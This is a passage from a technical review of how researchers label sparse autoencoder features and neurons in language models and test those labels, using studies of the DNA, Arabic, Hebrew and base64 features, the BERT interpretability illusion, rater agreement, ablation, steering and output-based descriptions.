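The label "Base64" would be true of all three features but would not tell them apart. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, found that this is common even when experts write the labels. Among 722 features from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B that an earlier project had labelled by hand, McCann found only 235 different labels, and "plural nouns" alone covered 101 features. The experts' notes on these features include distinctions that the label leaves out. Some are active in algebra or scientific writing, for instance, and others predict "are" and "were". Of the 70 features in the whole collection that had notes, 39 had one that hedged the label with a word such as "mostly" or "except".

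These figures probably exaggerate the problem for a typical dictionary. Many of the labelled features, especially in Gemma, come from the same conceptual area, and the "plural nouns" features span 18 layers. Features in different layers can reasonably share a description.

McCann proposes a test that would help with any label. The researcher finds a feature with similar activations, collects passages on which only one of the two features is active, and checks whether the label picks out the passages that activate the labelled feature. "Base64" would do little better than guessing at separating A/1/2357 from A/1/2364, while "letters in base64" should do well. The test takes more work than an ordinary check because it needs many comparisons for every feature.

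### Why the strongest examples mislead

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a neuron is active on 1,000 tokens in a sample of text. Thirty of them are in HTTP requests, with activations between 8 and 10. The other 970 are in Korean text, citations and dialogue, with activations between 0 and 7. The label "HTTP requests" fits all of the 20 strongest examples but only 3% of the tokens on which the neuron is active. Bricken and colleagues warn that this is why many polysemantic neurons look as if they respond to one thing.

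SAE features can have the same problem. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a LessWrong post, discusses a feature from Claude 3 Sonnet, a much larger model, that Anthropic labelled as the Golden Gate Bridge. According to the post, the label is right at very high activations, but Anthropic's own automated ratings classed the text at a typical activation as unrelated to the bridge.

One reply to the post argues that strong activations should count for more, since removing weak ones harms the model's predictions less. Bricken and colleagues make much the same argument for a one-layer model, where a feature's effect on the output scores is roughly proportional to its activation. This is a fair reason to weight examples by strength, but weighting doesn't always make a label accurate. In the invented example, it raises the share of HTTP requests from 3% to about 12%, because there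 are so many weak activations. The reply also concedes that weak activations still matter. If a feature combined the Golden Gate Bridge with positive sentiment, someone who read only the strongest examples would understand it when the bridge came up and misread it everywhere else.

### One neuron in four collections of text

Even a clear pattern in the strongest examples can depend on which texts the researcher searched. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, using BERT, a Google language model from 2018. BERT can represent a whole sentence as a list of 768 numbers, and the researchers treated each position in the list as a neuron. They computed these values for 624,712 sentences from four collections: questions posted on Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels.

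The Quora questions that activated neuron 221 most strongly were about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering dataset, the top sentences began with a date and described a historical event. In the novels, the top sentences described someone taking an object out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. A researcher with only one of these collections could have confidently written a label that would have failed on the other two.

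To find out how common this was, the team showed annotators sets of ten sentences. Some sets contained the top ten sentences for a randomly chosen neuron, some contained the top ten for a random direction in the space of 768 numbers, and the rest contained ten random sentences. The annotators knew which collection a set came from, but not whether its sentences were top examples or random. Two people looked in each set for a pattern that covered at least three of the ten sentences.

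| Sentences shown | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Annotators found patterns much more often in top examples than in random sentences, so they were not simply imagining them. But they found patterns as often for random directions as for neurons, although there is little reason to expect a random direction to stand for any one thing. A readable set of top examples is therefore weak evidence that a direction has a single meaning. Across the four collections, the team counted an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron.

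Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute much of the effect to how BERT arranges sentences. BERT gives similar sentences similar numbers, so the sentences furthest out in any direction are often close neighbours that share a topic. The four collections also occupy different regions of the space, and a simple classifier could usually identify a sentence's collection from its numbers. Searching another collection therefore returns a different group of neighbours.

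Some directions kept a meaning across collections. The team checked whether common words became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's value rose. Within a single collection, between 23% and 30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed a trend in all four collections, though this is still far more than expected by chance. The team recommends testing any interpretation on several datasets.

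The result doesn't apply directly to SAE features. A BERT neuron has a value for every sentence, so a researcher can always read its top ten, whereas an SAE feature may have no examples in a given collection. But an SAE feature that responds to several things can still look simpler than it is if the collection contains only one of them.

### Sampling every activation interval

In earlier work, Bricken and colleagues had themselves judged neurons mainly by the examples that activated them most strongly. For the 2023 paper, they divided the range from zero to each feature's highest activation into 11 equal intervals and took the same number of examples from each. If the highest activation is 11, the annotator sees as many examples between 0 and 1 as between 10 and 11. With the invented neuron above, HTTP requests would fill only the top two or three intervals, so the annotator would soon notice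 the Korean text and the citations.

Sampling evenly across intervals still doesn't give a typical sample of activations. If most of a feature's active tokens lie in the lowest interval, a label could fit the other ten intervals and be wrong for most of the active tokens. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* suggests printing each interval's share of the activations next to its examples, which would let readers see when this happens.

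*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025) goes further by estimating how well a label fits across all inputs, although it studies image-processing models. Its method shows raters the inputs most informative about the overall fit, then corrects for the uneven selection. This costs about 30 times less than choosing inputs at random. Combining several people's ratings in a way that allows for mistakes reduces the number of ratings needed by roughly another factor of five.

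Sampling by interval also does not reduce the problem with BERT, because all 11 intervals come from the same collection of text. That collection, the Pile, is broad, so the problem should be less severe than it would be with only novels or only Quora questions.

### The 2023 ratings

Bricken and colleagues used these samples to rate features and neurons by hand. The annotator formed one interpretation from the promoted tokens and the examples in every interval, then scored each interval separately against it. The rubric had five scored items:

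| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 |
| How well the strongly active tokens in the examples fit it | 0–5 |
| How well the promoted tokens fit it | 0–3 |
| If some promoted tokens don't fit, whether their effects are clearly separated in size from those that do | 0 or 1 |
| How specific the interpretation is | 0–3 |

The maximum is 14 rather than 15 because the one-point item applies only when the promoted tokens don't get a perfect score. That item allows for interference, which can slightly raise the scores of unrelated tokens.

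No item covers text that fits the label but doesn't activate the feature. If the annotator had labelled the digit feature A/1/2364 "base64", the feature might have lost a point or two for specificity and otherwise scored well, even though it doesn't activate on most of the letters in base64 text.

The work was slow, so the sample covers only 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. The median score was 12 for feature intervals and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 means the annotator could not form any hypothesis about what the neuron responds to. The team considered features with scores above 8 quite interpretable, but described this cut-off as very subjective.

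Intervals with stronger activations fitted their interpretations better than those with weaker activations, possibly because some learned directions are at a small angle to the ideal ones. Such a direction still responds strongly to the right text, but it also responds weakly to other things, which shows mainly when the activation is low.

Features from the model with shuffled weights also scored lower than those from the trained model, partly because of how the rubric awarded points. Shuffling makes the promoted tokens meaningless, so these features got no points for those tokens, however consistent their activating text was.

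All the scores came from one person, Adam Jermyn, who was an author of the paper and helped write the rubric. He was not supposed to know whether he was scoring a feature or a neuron, but he may sometimes have been able to guess, because neurons are active on a much larger share of text than features. Such guesses seem unlikely to account for a gap as large as 12 to 0. The more serious limit is that, with only one rater, we can't tell whether someone else would have chosen the same labels or given the same points.

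Neurons were also much harder to interpret than features in a larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), an updated version of a paper that Anthropic first published in 2024, describes a manual inspection of 50 random features and 50 random neurons from that model. The neurons usually responded to several unrelated contexts.

### Whether people agree on labels

Measuring agreement between raters requires more than one person to rate the same feature. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), five people rated 150 features of one model and seven people rated 192 features of another. They saw the features in random order and mostly did not know which SAE each one came from. Each feature had only one rater, so the study could compare types of SAE but not raters.

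Recent studies suggest that people agree well when they judge a label someone else has written. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two annotators rated the plausibility of automatic interpretations of 40 features without seeing each other's ratings, and agreed on whether the interpretation was good enough for 37 of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 for perfect agreement, was a high 0.83. However, accepting a plausible label is easier than arriving at the same one independently.

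People can also use a good label to predict what a feature responds to. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), three annotators read a label and two passages with similar meanings, then chose the passage they thought activated the feature. With labels from the best method, they were right on average for 43.67 of 50 features, compared with 25 expected from guessing. The activating passages were all strong examples, so the test provides little evidence about weaker ones.

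*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) uses no labels. Its participants had to find the odd one out among passages that activated a feature. They were right 65% of the time across 56 features, and 78% when the examples came from the strongest activations, compared with 20% for guessing. Accuracy fell for weaker activations but stayed above chance. This supports the 2023 finding that weak activations are harder to interpret, without relying on one person's rubric. But finding the odd one out only shows that people can see some common pattern, and two people might still describe it differently.

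There is much less evidence on labels that people write independently. For *C²R* (2026), three annotators repeated the whole process of explaining features and predicting activations for 30 features, but the paper compares them with a language model and not with one another. The BERT study comes closer to comparing annotators, since two people looked for patterns in the same sentences. Its annotators differed widely in how readily they saw patterns, with one recording 23 in 40 sets of sentences and another recording 40 in 25 sets. Bolukbasi and colleagues concluded that some patterns may have come more from the annotator's imagination than from the text.

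A feature from Anthropic's one-layer model shows how reasonable labels can differ. According to *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, a person labelled it as physical or body-related verbs, while a language model labelled it as physical actions and states that involve force or effort. Based on the strongest examples, the paper suggests a third description: verbs that take a body part as an argument, such as their object. New sentences could help decide between these descriptions, such as "She pushed the crate", which involves effort but names no body part, and "he closed his eyes", which names a body part but involves almost no effort.

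## How well do the DNA, Arabic, Hebrew and base64 labels fit?

For a few labels, a short program can decide whether text fits, so the test doesn't depend on a rater's judgement. DNA sequences use four letters, base64 uses 64 characters, and Arabic and Hebrew letters have their own ranges in Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character. Bricken and colleagues wrote a rule for each of these contexts and compared it with the feature that was most active there. All four features fit their labels well when they are strongly active. The overall correlation between feature and rule ranges from 0.38 for base64 to 0.80 for DNA, but much of the disagreement comes from the rules.

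### Turning a label into a score

The team calls each rule a proxy. It gives a string of tokens, s, the score

```
score(s) = log( P(s | context) / P(s) )
```

P(s | context) is the probability of the string s in text of the right kind, and P(s) is its probability in the training text as a whole. A score above zero means the string is more likely in the context than in general. The team used logarithms because a feature adds to the model's output scores, which are also on a logarithmic scale, so they expected training to favour features whose activations rise with evidence measured this way.

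To estimate P(s), they multiplied the overall frequencies of the tokens in the string, as if each token occurred independently of the others. For P(s | DNA), they treated DNA as a random string in which A, T, C and G each have a probability of 1/4. For base64, they gave each of the 64 permitted characters a probability of 1/64 and any other character a probability of 10⁻¹⁰.

The string AGTGCC splits into the tokens AGT and GCC. Its probability as DNA is (1/4)⁶, or about 0.00024. If each token makes up one in a million tokens of the training text, P(s) is 10⁻¹². The ratio of the DNA probability to P(s) is then about 240 million, and its natural logarithm is about 19. Every further token of the same length and rarity adds almost 10, so long sequences score far above zero. The DNA scores fell into two well-separated groups, and the team kept only the sign of each score.

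A feature's activation can depend on earlier text, so the rule scores several strings that end at the current token and keeps the highest score. This lets it detect a DNA sequence in the middle of an English sentence, because a string that starts where the DNA starts scores well even though longer strings that include the English words score badly.

The DNA strings must contain at least two tokens because a single token like CAT can also be an English word. CAT has a probability of 1/64 as DNA. If it makes up one in a million tokens overall, it scores about 10 on its own, and the rule would count the English word as DNA wherever it appears in capitals. Requiring two tokens means the token before CAT is scored too. If that token is a quotation mark, the DNA rule gives other characters the same 10⁻¹⁰ as the base64 rule, and quotation marks make up one token in 100, the two-token string scores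 about −9 and would not count as DNA.

For Arabic and Hebrew, the team did not need to model how the languages are spelled. Bayes' rule gives P(s | Arabic) = P(Arabic | s) × P(s) / P(Arabic), so P(s) cancels out of the score:

```
score(s) = log( P(Arabic | s) / P(Arabic) )
```

Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens. For a string of complete characters, the score takes one of two values. If every character belongs to an Arabic range, P(Arabic | s) is 1 and the score is about 6.6. Otherwise, the team sets P(Arabic | s) to 10⁻¹⁰ and the score is about −16.

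For tokens that hold only part of a character, the team looked at random occurrences of each one and counted how often it belonged to Arabic text. This test is generous because the cut-off is a score of zero, which only means that Arabic is as likely as usual. A fragment therefore passes if more than 0.13% of its occurrences are Arabic. Some bytes appear at the end of characters in many scripts, so the rule may sometimes count part of a Korean character as Arabic.

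### Precision and recall for the Arabic feature

A label can fit a feature badly in two ways, which precision and recall measure separately. Precision is the share of the tokens activating the feature that fit the label, and recall is the share of the tokens fitting the label that activate the feature. (Bricken and colleagues call these specificity and sensitivity.) A feature active on only one Arabic token would have a precision of 100% but almost no recall for Arabic. Because Arabic makes up 0.13% of the tokens, a feature active on every token would have perfect recall but a precision of 0.13%.

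The Arabic feature, A/1/3450, has a precision of 81%, about 620 times the base rate. Precision depends heavily on how strongly the feature is active. When it is barely active, only 25% of the tokens are in Arabic script, compared with 98% when its activation is above 5. Even 25% is about 190 times the base rate, so the weak activations are far from random, but most of them are on tokens that are not in Arabic script.

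*Scaling Monosemanticity* reports the same decline at weak activations in a much larger model and offers several possible reasons. Activation strength might represent the model's confidence that something is present. A feature might respond weakly to related things, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature seems to do with other San Francisco landmarks. Imperfect SAE directions or interference could also contribute, and the label might be slightly wrong in a way that shows only at low activations.

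Part of the mismatch for Arabic also comes from the rule. Scripts share spaces and most punctuation, and the rule counts these characters as non-Arabic. Activation on a full stop inside an Arabic sentence therefore lowers the measured precision, although few readers would call it a mistake. When Bricken and colleagues weighted each active token by the strength of its activation, most of the total came from Arabic script.

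The 81% is the feature's precision and doesn't measure its recall. In a hypothetical sample of a million tokens, 1,300 might be Arabic. If the feature is active on 1,000 tokens, 810 of them are Arabic and it misses the other 490 Arabic tokens, so its recall is 62%. If it is active on only 100 tokens with the same precision, its recall is 6%.

Bricken and colleagues report the Pearson correlation between the feature's activation and the rule's output over 40 million tokens, which is 0.74 for Arabic. This single figure reflects both kinds of error, but they do not report recall as a percentage. Crall (2023), in *The MCC approaches the geometric mean of precision and recall*, proves a result that helps in interpreting such figures. When two yes-or-no variables are both "no" in nearly all cases, their correlation is close to √(precision × recall). In the example with 1,000 active tokens, this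 gives √(0.81 × 0.62), or 0.71.

A correlation of 0.74 and a precision of 81% imply a recall of about 68%. This estimate is rough because activations vary in strength. The correlation is higher if activations on the wrong tokens are weak, and lower if activations on the right tokens are uneven. For example, suppose a feature is active on every token of some rare context and nowhere else, with a strength of 1 on half of them and 5 on the other half. Its precision and recall are perfect, but its correlation with a yes-or-no rule is only 0.83. The DNA feature's correlation of 0.80 therefore leaves less room for improvement than it seems to.

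### Where features and rules disagree

| Label | Feature | Correlation with the rule | Known causes of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA | A/1/2937 | 0.80 | The rule misses sequences with spaces, punctuation or missing letters |
| Arabic script | A/1/3450 | 0.74 | Other features cover the article "al-" and the first parts of split letters |
| Hebrew | A/1/416 | 0.55 | Another feature covers the first byte of most letters; the rule excludes spaces and punctuation |
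| Base64 | A/1/2357 | 0.38 | The rule also accepts hexadecimal; another feature covers single digits |

The DNA rule is too strict. Scientific papers often print sequences in groups of three, as in TGG AGT, and the rule rejects them because of the space. With the same invented frequencies as before, and a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ for the space, the score drops from 19 to about −4. Many sequences also begin with a prefix such as 5'-, which marks the end of the strand where reading starts. In 5'-TCT, the feature is active on the token '-, before the DNA letters. The prefix is not DNA, but DNA should follow it, and switching the feature off makes the model worse at predicting the next letters.

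To check these disagreements, the team read random examples at four levels of activation, including zero. In all but two of the cases where the feature and the rule disagreed, the feature was active on a DNA sequence that the strict four-letter rule missed. The rule also accepted one real sequence a token before the feature became active. The feature may miss the first few tokens of a sequence, perhaps because a few capital letters are not enough evidence. All ten random examples with an activation above 6 were DNA.

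Reading the disagreements reintroduces human judgement, and the readers already knew which label they were testing. This is probably harmless for DNA, since few people would dispute that TGG AGT is a nucleotide sequence. It would matter more for a less clearly defined label.

The base64 rule has the opposite fault, because it also accepts hexadecimal strings. Every hexadecimal character is also a base64 character. If P(s) is 10⁻¹⁵ for the string 3FA9C1, its probability as random base64, (1/64)⁶, gives it a score of about 10, which is high enough for the rule to accept it. A rule for hexadecimal, with 16 equally likely characters, would give it a score of about 18. Hexadecimal is therefore the better description, but the base64 rule doesn't include that comparison. In the model, a separate feature (A/1/3817) predicts hexadecimal strings. The base64 feature (A/1/2357) doesn't respond to them,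 which lowers its correlation with the rule.

The rule may also accept some ordinary text. A three-letter string has a probability of 1 in 262,144 as random base64, so unless the rule requires longer strings, any three-letter token rarer than this will pass, whatever it means. Bricken and colleagues think the rule's breadth explains most of the low correlation. They also built a rule for hexadecimal but did not use it in the paper. Requiring the base64 score to be higher than the hexadecimal score would be a simple way to check their explanation.

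### Features that fill each other's gaps

Some of the disagreement comes from the features themselves. In the random examples of Arabic text, A/1/3450 was inactive on five occurrences of ال ("al-", the Arabic definite article). Another Arabic feature, A/1/3134, was active in exactly those places. When a letter is split into two tokens, A/1/3450 typically responds only to the second, and A/1/3399 responds to the first. A fully accurate label for A/1/3450 would be something like "Arabic script, except for the article and the first tokens of split letters".

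Hebrew has a similar division, with A/1/1016 covering the byte `\xd7`, which begins most Hebrew letters. Bricken and colleagues suggest that this explains some of the main feature's missing recall. It probably doesn't explain all of it. If every Hebrew letter took two tokens, and the main feature was equally active on the second token of each and on nothing else, its recall would be 50% and its precision 100%. That gives a correlation of 0.71, well above the measured 0.55.

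The rest of the gap has several likely sources. The Hebrew feature is weakly active on other languages with non-Latin scripts, which is a real error if the label is "Hebrew". Some of its strong activations are on spaces and punctuation, which the Hebrew rule excludes, like the Arabic rule. Uneven activations on Hebrew letters would lower the correlation further. The paper does not say how much each source contributes, so the 0.55 correlation does not show how well the label alone fits.

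DNA is the only one of the four contexts for which the team found just one dedicated feature, A/1/2937. By the end of a long DNA sequence, no other feature is active. This probably helps explain why A/1/2937 has the highest correlation of the four.

Features unrelated to scripts have similar gaps. *Towards Monosemanticity* focuses more on precision than recall, because a feature that is active only in one rare context can't be polysemantic in the usual way. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* focuses on recall, and its method doesn't need a rule or a label. A language model writes ten passages imitating 15 that activate a feature, and the feature's score is the share of those ten that also activate it.

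The paper applied this to an SAE with about a million features, trained on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. Among 1,347 features that had scored very well on an automated test of interpretability, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. To check whether the new passages were at fault, people compared some that had failed to activate a feature with real activating examples. They rated 79% of the failures indistinguishable from the real examples, and gave the same rating to 83% of further real examples. So a feature can have a clear label and still fail to activate on much of the text its label describes, although only about 6% of these features failed on half or more of the passages.

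These figures come from the easier features. The method needs at least 15 activating passages from two million tokens, and the feature must still respond when the passages are cut short. At this dictionary size, about 79% of features failed one of these conditions. The score counts passages, not tokens, so a feature that skipped every "al-" in an Arabic passage could still score well.

In the same paper, average recall fell as dictionaries got larger. One known cause is feature absorption, in which a narrow feature replaces a broader one on some of the inputs that the broader one should cover. For example, a feature for mathematics may stay at zero on algebra because a feature for algebra is active there. Training favours this because it penalises one active feature less than two. The gap at "al-" looks much the same, so recall may sometimes be better measured for a group of features, such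 as the three for base64, than for one.

### The closest neurons

An SAE would add little if the layer already had a neuron for Arabic and a neuron for DNA. Bricken and colleagues therefore looked for the neuron whose activations correlated most with each feature's. The Arabic and Hebrew features both correlated most with A/neurons/489. This neuron responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic is only a small part of what activates it.

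The correlation between this neuron and the Hebrew feature is only 0.1. By Crall's formula, an on/off neuron would have about that correlation if it were active on every token where the feature is active, and on 99 other tokens for each of those. The neuron closest to the base64 feature, A/neurons/470, has a correlation of 0.18 with it. This neuron responds to base64, but also to code, HTML labels and parts of web addresses, and it mostly promotes other tokens, such as the endings of file names. DNA makes up a tiny share of what activates the neuron closest to the DNA feature.

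In case correlation had missed a good neuron, the team also looked through the 20 strongest examples for every neuron. Arabic script appeared in only one neuron's list, in a single example. Of the other 19 examples in that list, 18 were in English and one was in Cyrillic script. No neuron had letters from the main Hebrew range among its top examples. The neuron with the largest weight in the DNA feature's direction had no DNA among its top examples. The Arabic feature's direction is spread over many neurons. Twenty-seven have weights of at least 0.1 in absolute value, and the three largest by that measure are all negative.

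This rules out a one-to-one match between these features and neurons. The neurons together still contain the information, because the SAE computes every feature from their 512 values. A researcher who already had the Arabic rule could train a simple classifier on those values to detect Arabic text. The SAE produced an Arabic feature without anyone specifying Arabic in advance, and a similar feature appeared in a second language model.

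### Labels that are hard to test

A rule like these is also useful for choosing between competing labels. Neuronpedia lists two automatic labels for one GPT-2 small feature. One is "Hebrew text", and the other describes characters from non-Latin scripts, "particularly Arabic letters". Counting how many of the feature's active tokens fall in the Hebrew and Arabic ranges of Unicode would mostly settle which label fits better, without any further reading.

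Few labels allow this. Bricken and colleagues say they "cherry-picked" the four features to be easier to analyse, and that most features, such as one for text about fantasy games, would be difficult to capture with a simple rule. *Scaling Monosemanticity* likewise says that the technique does not extend to more abstract features. For Claude 3 Sonnet, the team had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well about 1,000 activating examples fitted each of four labels. These ratings estimate precision, but the paper reports that recall was harder to measure rigorously at scale.

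The selection may also make the features look better than average. Nearly every token in Arabic, Hebrew and DNA text shows what kind of text it is, which makes the text easy to identify for both the language model and the researcher. Legal writing is harder to identify because words such as "party", "notice" and "shall" also occur in ordinary prose, so the model has to combine weak clues. A legal feature might therefore have more false positives than the Arabic feature, or might respond only to the most formulaic passages.

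The four correlations are not enough to answer this question, and anyone testing a "legal language" label would first have to decide which texts it covers. One researcher might count contracts, statutes and court judgments, while another might add software licences and news reports about trials, so the same feature would get different scores from the two. A researcher could use a collection of contracts and judgments instead of a rule, but this would count every name, date and address in those documents as legal language and leave out the licence at the top of a software file.

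## Does a feature affect the output as its label suggests?

Even if a label perfectly matches the text that activates a feature, the language model may not use that feature. SAEs are trained only on neuron values, which reflect patterns in the text as well as anything the model has learned. An SAE could therefore find a direction that tracks Hebrew even if that direction had no effect on the rest of the model. SAEs find features for some single words even in a model with shuffled weights.

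A feature's effect on the output is separate evidence, because SAE training doesn't use the weights that turn neuron values into next-token scores. If a feature is active on DNA sequences and also makes DNA tokens more likely, the SAE can't have produced that agreement by copying patterns in the text. Bricken and colleagues looked for such agreement by calculating each feature's effect from the model's weights, removing features, and fixing features at high values while the model generated text.

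### Logit weights

A feature's logit weight for a token is the amount that one unit of activation adds to the model's score for that token. One multiplication gives the weights for the whole vocabulary:

```
logit weights = d · W_down · N · W_unembed
```

Here d is the feature's direction, W_down is the MLP's second table of weights, and W_unembed is the final table, which produces the scores. N approximates layer normalization, which recentres and rescales the residual stream just before the final table. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only differences between logit weights matter. The team shifted each feature's logit weights so that their median was zero.

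The top tokens for the DNA feature are all combinations of nucleotide letters, such as AGT and GCC. Most tokens have weights near zero for the Hebrew feature, but a small, separate group has high weights. This group contains Hebrew characters and `\xd7`, the byte that begins most of them. The Arabic feature has a similar group, with `\xd8` and `\xd9` as the first bytes. The separation is less sharp for base64 because many tokens occur both in base64 and elsewhere, such as "fr", which is also an abbreviation for French.

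In a one-layer model, these weights are nearly exact, because only layer normalization comes between the MLP's output and the final table. A feature's effect on a score isn't quite proportional to its activation, because layer normalization rescales the stream by an amount that also depends on everything else in the stream at that token.

In a deeper model, later blocks also read the feature's direction, and they can strengthen it, cancel it or turn it into something else. Researchers often multiply the direction by the final table anyway, a shortcut known as the logit lens, which captures only the direct path to the output.

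Even in a one-layer model, a feature with a large logit weight may have little effect on the output. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the DNA feature has a logit weight of 1.5 for AGT and an activation of 4. It adds 6 to AGT's score, which multiplies the odds of AGT by about 400. If AGT had a probability of 0.1% without the feature, it now has about 29%. But if other features had lowered that probability to one in a billion, it rises only to about one in 2.5 million. Bricken and colleagues list this suppression by other features as one of three ways in which logit weights could mislead. The weights could also be too small to matter at the activations that occur in practice, or the approximation of layer normalization could be poor. Running the model with and without the feature checks for all three problems.

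### Removing a feature

To ablate the Arabic feature, A/1/3450, the team ran the model on a passage as far as the MLP and calculated the feature's activation at every token. They then subtracted its contribution from the neuron values and ran the rest of the model to get its predictions.

In one short passage, the feature was active on every token. Removing it made the model worse at predicting every token in Arabic script and better at predicting the full stop. This fits the label, because a feature that promotes Arabic letters should make a full stop less likely at the end of a sentence. The same pattern appeared, with smaller effects, in passages where the feature was about half as active. In all these examples, the only tokens that the feature made less likely were punctuation marks that Arabic shares with other scripts.

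Ablation has the advantage of using text on which the feature is normally active, but it can understate a feature's effect when other features have similar effects. The three base64 features in run A/1 promote many of the same tokens, so if more than one is active, removing one may change little. A small effect is therefore weak evidence that the model does not use a feature.

### Fixing a feature at a high value

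The third test, called steering, adds a feature where it would normally be absent. Bricken and colleagues gave the model the text "1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8,9,10", which even a very weak model should continue with more numbers. They then set the Arabic feature to the highest value they had observed and let the model write. They report that the output matched the Arabic label, and that when they fixed other features, the output matched those labels too.

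A model would not normally continue a list of numbers in Arabic script, so if it did so during steering, the intervention would have to be the cause. But the model may never have had a strongly active Arabic feature after a list of digits during training. Steering can therefore show that a feature is able to produce an effect, but ablation is better evidence of what the feature does in ordinary text.

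To check typical features as well as hand-picked ones, the team gave Claude labels based on activating text and asked it which tokens each feature promotes. Half of the tokens it chose from were among the feature's top tokens, and the rest were random. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. Labels based on activating text therefore help predict which tokens a feature promotes, but they miss a good deal of its effect on the output.

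### Different labels for input and output

A feature can respond to one concept and promote another. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active mainly on business and financial text about competition, and that promotes the concept of war. Someone who knows both what activates the feature and what it promotes can guess that it helps with phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

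The team compared labels that a language model wrote from three kinds of evidence. The first, and the usual one, was text that activates the feature. The second was the tokens that the logit lens predicts the feature will promote or suppress most. The third was the tokens whose scores changed most when the team fixed the feature at a high value in 32 random passages.

The researchers tested every label on both input and output. In the input test, another language model read the label and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passed if the first five produced a higher average activation than the other five. In the output test, they fixed the feature at several high values while the model being studied continued prompts such as "I think", then did the same with two other features chosen at random. A judge model read the label and tried to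 pick out which of the three sets of texts was written under the labelled feature, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

These are the pass rates for SAE features from the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B:

| Evidence behind the label | Input test | Output test |
|---|---|---|
| Activating text | 56.6% | 49.2% |
| Logit lens | 50.1% | 56.5% |
| Score changes | 44.7% | 54.9% |
| All three, in one prompt | 66.6% | 64.9% |
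| All three, as separate labels joined together | 57.7% | 66.9% |

Labels generally do better on the test that matches their evidence, whether input or output, and combining both kinds of evidence improves both results. The logit lens also takes very little compute, since it needs no text. But for residual-stream features in Llama 3.1 8B, labels from activating text did better on the output test, passing 71.8% of the time compared with 64.2% for labels from the logit lens. The researchers also describe the output test as fairly noisy.

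They then compared the activating-text and logit-lens labels of 100 features by hand. The two were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, the output label was a more general version of the input label, and for another 23% the two described different aspects that made sense together. One such feature had the input label "references to political events and milestones" and an output label about days, weeks and months. For the remaining 13%, the labels had no clear connection. The comparison used only labels that passed both tests, so careless labelling probably doesn't explain most of the differences.

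The promoted tokens can also help researchers find text that activates a feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built prompts for 1,850 Gemma-2-2B features with no known activating text, using the features' output-based labels and top tokens. These prompts activated 62% of the features in the residual stream and 9% of those in the MLP layers. In most successful cases, a start-of-text marker and a single token were enough.

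### How the two sides change with depth

Whether a feature is easier to describe by its input or its output depends partly on its layer. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured this for 100 random features in every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They used the logit lens to find each feature's top 20 tokens. A feature's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that are among those 20. For the output score, they amplified the feature after the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measured how likely the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens became.

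Features in the first half of each model tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. The pattern reversed in the last third. Features in between scored low on both, and few features anywhere scored high on both.

The logit lens can mislead in early layers because it skips the layers that follow. For example, a feature in layer 8 is active on "primary", and its top 20 tokens under the logit lens include "primary" in various spellings. But when Arad and colleagues amplified it strongly, the model wrote "school" over and over. Later layers seem to have used the feature as a sign that the previous word was "primary", and predicted what usually follows. By contrast, a feature in layer 22 with "hair" as its top token made the model write fluently about hair when amplified moderately, and repeat the word "hair" when amplified too strongly.

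This also helps explain why logit lens labels did worse in early layers on Gur-Arieh and colleagues' output test. In those layers, the labels may partly be a second description of the input.

### Swapping neuron values to test a label

A label can correctly name what a neuron or feature responds to even if the model doesn't use that neuron or feature for a given task. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested for this with labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

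Huang and colleagues first checked how well the labels matched the neurons' activations. They picked 300 labels at random from those with the highest automatic scores. On average, a neuron was active on 64% of the test sentences that fitted its label, and 50% of the text that activated it fitted the label. These figures are recall and precision as defined above, although Huang and colleagues swap the two names.

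They then tested whether the model relied on the labelled neurons. Suppose several neurons have labels about years. A researcher runs the model on "The year after 2000 is" and records those neurons' values, then runs it on "The year after 2023 is" with the neurons set to the recorded values. If the model relies on those neurons for the year, it should now answer 2001. The actual tests covered numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, in tasks such as putting a verb into the past tense or naming a country's capital.

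The team chose neurons for each swap by their GPT-4 labels, at random, or by how closely their activations tracked the relevant words. On most tasks, swapping neurons chosen by label changed the answer about as often as swapping random ones. Choosing by labels about numbers worked better than choosing at random, but far worse than choosing by activation. The layers did contain neurons that affected the answer, particularly near the start of the model, but the labels were a poor guide to which ones.

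This 2023 result doesn't transfer directly to SAE features. Neurons are often polysemantic, and the team found no task where swapping a single neuron changed the answer. The test is also stricter than the ablations on Anthropic's one-layer model, which can reveal small changes in probability. A swap succeeds only if the model gives a different, specified answer.

### Interpretability and usefulness for steering

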